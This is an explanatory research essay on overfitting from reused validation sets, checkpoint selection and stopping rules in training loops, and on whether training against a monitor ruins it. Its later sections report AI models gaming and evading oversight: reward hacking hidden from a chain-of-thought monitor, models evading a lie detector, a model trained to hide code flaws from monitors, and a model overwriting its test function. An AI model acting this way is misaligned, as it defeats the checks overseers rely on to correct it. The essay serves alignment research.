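The evidence from machine learning benchmarks is more reassuring than the theory. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews two large studies from 2019. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, image collections that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy was clearly lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over. If years of selection had mainly picked lucky models, those improvements would have disappeared. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

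Blum and Hardt's real example, a Kaggle contest on photo quality, supports this. The 200 teams made 1,830 submissions, with public scores based on 3,600 photos and final scores on another 8,400. Scores on the two sets differed by no more than chance would explain. The Ladder would have produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, so it would have added little protection but also done little harm.

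Bertran and colleagues tested a possible explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. They gave research agents (programs in which a language model plans, writes and runs experiments) eight machine learning tasks, including image classification, language modelling and training a reward model on the comparisons published by Bai and colleagues. An agent tried up to several hundred variations and saw a validation score for each. Scores on untouched data stayed close to the validation scores throughout.

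A second model then summarized each winning recipe in at most 32 tokens, and a new agent that had never seen the validation data tried to reproduce the result. In 38 of 41 cases, the agent came within 5% of the original validation score or beat it. A summary that short can't carry much information about lucky validation examples.

In another version of the experiment, the agents received one bit instead of the numerical score, which told them only whether the new model beat the best so far. They did as well or slightly better on untouched data in all eight tasks. On the five classification tasks, the gap between scores on validation and untouched data ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 percentage points.

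Describing the choices in a filtering loop also takes few bits, fewer than 14 for six choices among five checkpoints. But the validation sets in these eight tasks had at least 5,000 examples or, for language modelling, 5 million tokens. For the same number of choices, the upper bound on optimism is more than three times as high with 500 questions as with 5,000.

### Where selection on validation scores failed

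Bertran and colleagues also made their agents overfit by giving them the validation examples and telling them to maximize the validation score at all costs. In several tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. When fresh agents tried to reproduce these results from a short description, the extra gains disappeared.

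Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, study a search that builds on its earlier selections, as a filtering loop can. Their research agent keeps a population of candidate solutions to Kaggle competitions and repeatedly modifies those that score well. A candidate that scores well by luck can therefore become the starting point for many later ones.

In earlier work on a similar agent, Toledo and colleagues (2025) found that picking the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. This overstates how much a better validation signal could achieve. The same test scores picked the submission and decided the medal, so part of the gain comes from picking submissions that scored well on the test by chance.

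Hambardzumyan and colleagues first let the agents evaluate their own solutions, with data splits that changed from one candidate to the next. Performance peaked early and then declined. In the main version, a separate program scored every candidate on the same hidden examples, and a further hidden set decided the final submission. Average rank on the competition leaderboards, as a percentile, was as follows:

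| Evaluation | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the agents, on changing splits | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| By a separate program, on fixed hidden examples | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Choosing the final submission by the scores that had guided the whole search worked almost as well as choosing it by scores on the second hidden set, and test performance kept improving. The researchers conclude that noisy and inconsistent evaluation, not memorization of the validation data, caused the earlier decline. Candidates had won because of an easy split or a bug. In one case, faulty evaluation code gave perfect scores regardless of the data, which ruined the rest of the search.

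The conditions explain much of the difference between these results. Reuse did little harm when an outside program scored every candidate on the same large hidden set. It did a lot of harm when agents could train on the validation examples, or when candidates were scored unreliably and on different examples. A filtering loop that keeps its held-out questions out of training and scores every checkpoint on the same ones resembles the cases where reuse did little harm, except that its question set is smaller.

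The comparison is less favourable with a learned reward model, because the model can be wrong in the same direction on every question. Such an error is closer to the evaluation bug than to an easy split, and a fixed hidden set doesn't correct it. In a filtering loop, the reward model's errors are therefore probably a greater danger than overfitting to the held-out questions.

### What each protection fixes

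The protections below address different errors, so a developer may need more than one.

| Protection | Luck with the held-out questions | The stopping model's own errors | Errors shared with the training proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions every round | Prevents build-up | No effect | No effect |
| A different stopping model every round | No effect | Prevents build-up | Helps only if the new model lacks them |
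| Retraining the stopping model on new human comparisons | No effect | Reduces those caused by unfamiliar answers | Reduces them if the new labels are free of them |
| A margin or pass mark instead of the highest score | Reduces | Reduces | No effect |
| A final test, used once | Reveals | Reveals if another judge marks it | Reveals if an independent judge marks it |

Using new questions in each round helps mainly because it increases the total number of questions. With 500 new questions in each of six rounds, or 3,000 in total, earlier choices carry no information about the last set, so the upper bound on the last score's optimism falls from 9.8 to 4.0 points. Using all 3,000 in every round gives the same bound and more precise choices, but requires six times as much scoring. Dividing the original 500 into six sets of about 83 leaves the bound at 9.8 points and makes each choice noisier.

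This arithmetic leaves out that new questions keep the last score free of bias from earlier rounds, even if the developer has studied all the earlier scores and changed settings in response. The developer should still score every checkpoint in a round, and any earlier checkpoint still under consideration, on the same new questions.

Using a different stopping model in each round prevents one model's errors from influencing every choice. In the example with lists, making all six choices with one model adds 0.10 of that model's error to the final score. With six models whose errors are independent, the final score contains only the 0.016 from the last choice. The average gain in gold reward is the same in both cases, but the final score reflects it more accurately with rotation. Rotation helps less when the models share a base model or preference data. The developer also has to rescore the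 current checkpoint with each new model before comparing it with its successors.

Retraining keeps the stopping model's training data similar to the answers it has to score. New comparisons improved the reward models that Wolf and colleagues used for training. They should also improve a stopping model, provided the developer doesn't train the proxy on the same comparisons, which would give the two models more errors in common. Using the same labellers for both models has a similar drawback.

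A pass mark limits how often the held-out score affects the run. Suppose the developer carries each round's last checkpoint forward unless it fails a check, and otherwise uses one fixed alternative. Six such decisions carry at most 4.2 nats of information, which gives a ceiling of 6.4 points with 500 questions. If the check fails only 10% of the time, the ceiling is 4.4 points. Chang and colleagues found the last checkpoint hard to beat in ordinary fine-tuning, so it is a reasonable default early in a loop. It becomes a worse default once overoptimization begins, so the check must be able to detect overoptimization.

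Dwork and colleagues propose a related procedure, SparseValidate, which returns only yes or no and stops after a set number of yes answers. A developer could use it to check whether each checkpoint's score has fallen more than five points below the best so far, and end the run at the first yes. Thirty checks then have only 31 possible outcomes, which gives a ceiling of 5.9 points.

The developer can also make the choice partly random. Xu and Raginsky discuss a rule that, for scores between 0 and 1, picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(b × score). The optimism of one choice is then at most b/(2n). With n = 500 questions and b = 20, the bound is two points, but a checkpoint that scores five points higher than another is only 2.7 times as likely to be picked, so most of the benefit of choosing is lost.

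A final test makes the reported result more reliable but does not improve the model. Its score has no selection optimism if the developer has kept its questions out of every earlier decision, but it can reveal errors in the stopping model only if a different judge scores the answers. The test becomes less independent once the developer acts on the result. For example, using 500 test questions to choose between the last checkpoint and an earlier one can make the winner's score up to 2.6 points too high on average.

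## Is selecting with a signal safer than training on it?

Instead of holding back a second reward model, a developer could add it to the filter, so that each round keeps only answers that both models rate highly. The usual worry is that the model being trained will learn to exploit the second reward model, making it useless as a check. The clearest argument for holding a signal back concerns tests of whether a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers intend, and this argument applies only partly to selecting checkpoints.

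### Discarding failures or training them away

In March 2025 Matt MacDermott argued that checking models with a misalignment detector is very different from training against it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay, restates his example. Developers have a list of training ideas, 10% of which would produce an aligned model, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

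Suppose the developers try ideas at random, discard every model that fails, and keep the first that passes. In 100 attempts, about ten models are aligned, and nine of them pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and nine of those pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

The developers could instead penalize the model during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that a small change in weights could turn any misaligned model that fails the test into a misaligned model that passes. Training will probably make that change, in which case nearly every model passes but still only 10% are aligned. MacDermott acknowledges that nobody can be sure which path training would take.

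Even selection achieves little if good models are rare and the test is poor. If 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass the test as misaligned ones, discarding the models that fail raises the chance of alignment from 1% to about 2%.

### Training can change two things at once

A published reply to MacDermott puts the argument in terms of odds. By Bayes' rule,

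odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned).

The fraction at the end is the test's likelihood ratio. In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test and the ratio is 9, so a model that passes has even odds of being aligned. Training on the test lowers the ratio, possibly to 1, where passing gives no information about alignment. But training may also make aligned models more common. If the ratio falls to 1, training on the test still gives better odds than selecting with it when more than half of the trained models are aligned. If the ratio falls only to 3, more than a quarter need to be aligned.

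The reply also disputes how much the small distance between failing and passing models matters, because the result of training also depends on the rest of the reward. If the rest of the reward is already ten units higher for the failing version, a one-unit bonus for passing will hardly change the outcome.

Selection also takes more training runs. Only 18% of models pass in MacDermott's example, so developers need an average of 5.6 complete runs to get one that passes. If they can do only three, there is a 55% chance that none passes. A method that produces an acceptable model on the first attempt may be the better choice even if its test results are less informative.

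### Attempts that fail together

Another objection to MacDermott's calculation is that it treats each attempt as independent. Training ideas tend to work or fail together, because the same people thought of them and their success depends on the same facts about AI. Alignment may be easy enough that many of the ideas would succeed, or so hard that almost none would.

In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, there is still a 50% chance that it is aligned. But if the first fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10%, because the failure was evidence against all the ideas. Developers who keep trying until a model passes will always get a pass eventually, but that model will be aligned only 10% of the time, the same as without the test.

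In a milder case, there is a 20% chance that half the ideas work and an 80% chance that none do. Retrying until a model passes then yields an aligned model 18% of the time, which is better than 10% but far from 50%. Developers would do better to treat repeated failures as a reason to change their approach.

### Checkpoints of one run

Checkpoints from the same run are much more alike than separate training ideas. *Compositional RL* (2026) saves a checkpoint every three training steps and scores it on 16 development questions, with one answer to each. Training stops after 25 evaluations without improvement, and the paper reports the best-scoring checkpoint. Two models three steps apart are nearly identical, and a single question moves the score by six points, so if one fails and the next passes, the most likely explanation is luck.

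Checkpoints also differ from fresh draws because training pushes them all in one direction. Each round raises the training proxy's score, and any error that the stopping signal shares with the proxy raises the signal too. Overoptimized checkpoints may then pass as often as good ones. Suppose half the checkpoints are good and 90% of the good ones pass:

| Overoptimized checkpoints that pass | Likelihood ratio | Good checkpoints among those that pass |
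|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 30% | 3 | 75% |
| 90% | 1 | 50% |
| 100% | 0.9 | 47% |

At a ratio of 1, choosing a checkpoint that passes is no better than choosing one at random. Below 1, it is worse.

The eight-round toy run shows how this can happen. A checkpoint counts as good if its gold gain is at least 0.85, as it is in rounds two to six. With an error-free signal and a pass mark of 0.85, exactly those five pass, and their average gain is 0.94. With a shared error of c = 0.5 and a pass mark of 2.0, five checkpoints also pass, but they are rounds four to eight. They include three of the five good checkpoints and two of the three poor ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9. Their average gain is 0.85, the same as for all eight rounds.

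The choice among passing checkpoints also matters. MacDermott's developers keep the first model that passes, whereas in practice developers usually look for the highest score. In this run, round four is the first to pass and is the best checkpoint, while round seven has the highest score and a gain of 0.77. Keeping the first model that passes limits how much a growing error can affect the choice. But it found the best checkpoint here partly by luck, since a pass mark of 2.2 would have selected round six, and one of 2.3 would have selected nothing.

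Separate runs with different random seeds are closer to MacDermott's fresh draws. But they share a training proxy, so they may all learn to exploit the same fault in it. Using the stopping signal to choose among runs would be more useful if each run's proxy were trained on different preference data or from a different base model.

### Does stopping amount to optimizing a second reward?

A December 2022 post by LawrenceC discusses shard theory, a research programme on how rewards shape an agent's values. In the comments, one person supposed that developers would stop training when a second proxy is high, and so would end up selecting for the sum of the two proxies. The commenter added that reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty is in general just reinforcement learning on a different objective.

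Another commenter disagreed, and argued that the process is mechanically unlike training on a combined reward because no gradients pass through the stopping criterion. Picking the best of 12 random seeds also supplies at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of selection, which the commenter thought was far too little to count as optimizing the combined reward.

The point about gradients is weaker for a filtering loop, because the training proxy doesn't supply gradients there either. The point about quantity is much stronger than that one. Picking one of four answers to each of 3,000 questions can carry up to 4,200 nats of information per round, while picking one of five checkpoints carries at most 1.6. Moving the second reward model from the stopping rule into the filter could therefore increase its influence more than two thousandfold.

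But light selection is no protection against shared error, because the stopping signal can do harm just by rating an overoptimized model highly.

### Two reward models from one gold source

A third commenter proposed an experiment to settle the question, using the artificial gold reward model of Gao and colleagues. The gold model would label two separate samples of answers. A reward model trained on the first sample would be used to train the language model, and one trained on the second would be used to decide when to stop. The gold model would then score the chosen checkpoint. The aim was to find the best use of a limited number of gold labels. The commenter also suggested training the stopping model on a different mix of answers, on deliberately altered ones, or on especially hard cases.

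Under a fixed budget, labels used for the stopping model are no longer available to the training proxy. The scaling law of Aouad and colleagues suggests that the resulting loss is small. If the peak gain is proportional to √(log M), cutting the proxy's comparisons from 10,000 to 5,000 lowers the gain by about 4%. On the toy curve, a developer loses the same amount by stopping at round five instead of round four. Splitting the labels would therefore be worthwhile if it prevented a delay of more than one round.

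Nobody appears to have published this experiment in full, though several studies contain parts of it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close. The researchers trained models on medical and science questions using an AI judge, the verifier, that checked answers against lists of criteria, and a separate panel of judges scored the results. Before training, the weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 76% to 82% of judgments, and the stronger, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%. The stronger verifier reduced reward hacking, but throughout training the panel rejected some of the criteria that verifier had newly credited. The researchers used the panel to measure reward hacking, not to decide when to stop training.

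*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) has both a gold reward model and a checkpoint rule. The researchers recorded the average reward on validation prompts every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint with the highest average. This was a routine part of their procedure in a study of a different training method. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* based early stopping on a detector of reward hacking rather than a second reward model.

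Like the experiments of Coste and colleagues, this one would probably understate shared error because its labels come from a gold model. A good result would show only that stopping works against errors specific to the training proxy, which is the easier case.

### When models learn to evade a detector

There is more evidence on whether training on a second signal ruins that signal, though most of it comes from reinforcement learning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes results on both sides. OpenAI researchers penalized a model whenever a monitor found signs of reward hacking in its written reasoning. The model kept hacking but stopped writing about it. However, the monitor had access only to the reasoning, not the model's actions, so hiding the intention was the easiest way to avoid the penalty.

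The research group FAR trained models with a lie detector that reads their internal activity. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, or when a strong KL penalty kept the model near an honest starting point, they lied less than 25% of the time. Training on a signal can therefore produce the intended behavior if the signal is good enough, though in this experiment only about 10 percentage points in detection rate separated failure from success.

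Using several signals may help too. Anthropic trained a model to hide flaws in code while avoiding detection. When a single monitor read either the finished code or the reasoning, the model found ways to use its reasoning to defeat the monitor. When one monitor read the code and another read the reasoning, the model couldn't use its reasoning to do better without alerting the second monitor.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a language model whose reward from an automatic verifier rose during training while its correctness fell. The researchers then audited some of the answers and used the audited labels to correct the training updates, after which correctness rose again. A stopping rule could at best have selected the model from before correctness fell.

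The essay concludes that developers should train on some signals and keep others for evaluation, choosing the two groups so that they don't fail on the same cases. That seems right for filtering loops too. Adding a second reward model to the filter may well improve the answers, but the developer then needs a third to decide when to stop.

### Penalizing flagged answers or removing them

A benchmark published in December 2025 compares two ways of using a monitor during training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on programming problems, and left a loophole that let the model overwrite the function that tested its code. Every unprotected run found the loophole within 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. By the end, the model exploited it on 79% of evaluation problems, compared with almost none before training.

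A monitor then flagged suspicious answers. Under the penalty, a flagged answer lost as much reward as a correct solution earned. Screening excluded flagged answers from the update. The researchers tried monitors of different quality and ran each combination three times.

The penalty suppressed hacking better than screening did, which would be unexpected if penalties mainly taught evasion. With a perfect monitor, hacking stayed near zero under the penalty and reached 0.9% under screening. Across all runs, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Screening probably did worse because it only withholds the reward for a flagged answer and does not discourage similar behavior. Answers that solved the problem but also overwrote the test function were not flagged, and they became more common. However, coding scores were about 2.3 points higher under screening at the same monitor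 accuracy, because a mistaken penalty also discourages good code.

In the one penalty run that failed, the penalty was too small to make hacking worse than giving an ordinary wrong answer. A wrong answer in the right format received a reward of 0.5, and a hack that escaped the monitor received 3.5. The monitor caught 90% of hacks, and the penalty of 3 reduced their reward to 0.5, so the average reward for a hack was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. A penalty of 3.4 would have lowered that average to 0.44, below the reward for a wrong answer.

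There were also signs that the models were evading the monitors. In runs where hacking became established, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In one such run, the answers grew unusually long, and the AI judge was less accurate on long answers. Another run seemed to produce more misleading code comments. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) guards against such comments by instructing the judge to assess what an answer does and disregard the explanations that come with it. There were too few runs to establish that the models had learned to evade the monitors.

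Both methods use the signal during training, unlike choosing a checkpoint afterwards. Screening removes individual answers, so the monitor affects what the model learns at every step, just as a second reward model in the filter would. Choosing a checkpoint after a run doesn't change any of its updates, and it affects the training data only if later rounds start from that checkpoint. The benchmark therefore compares two ways of training on a signal and has no arm that keeps the signal out of training. If a developer had only stopped these runs when hacking appeared, they would have kept a model from around step 80 and lost more than half of the training, whereas the successful penalty runs continued to step 200.
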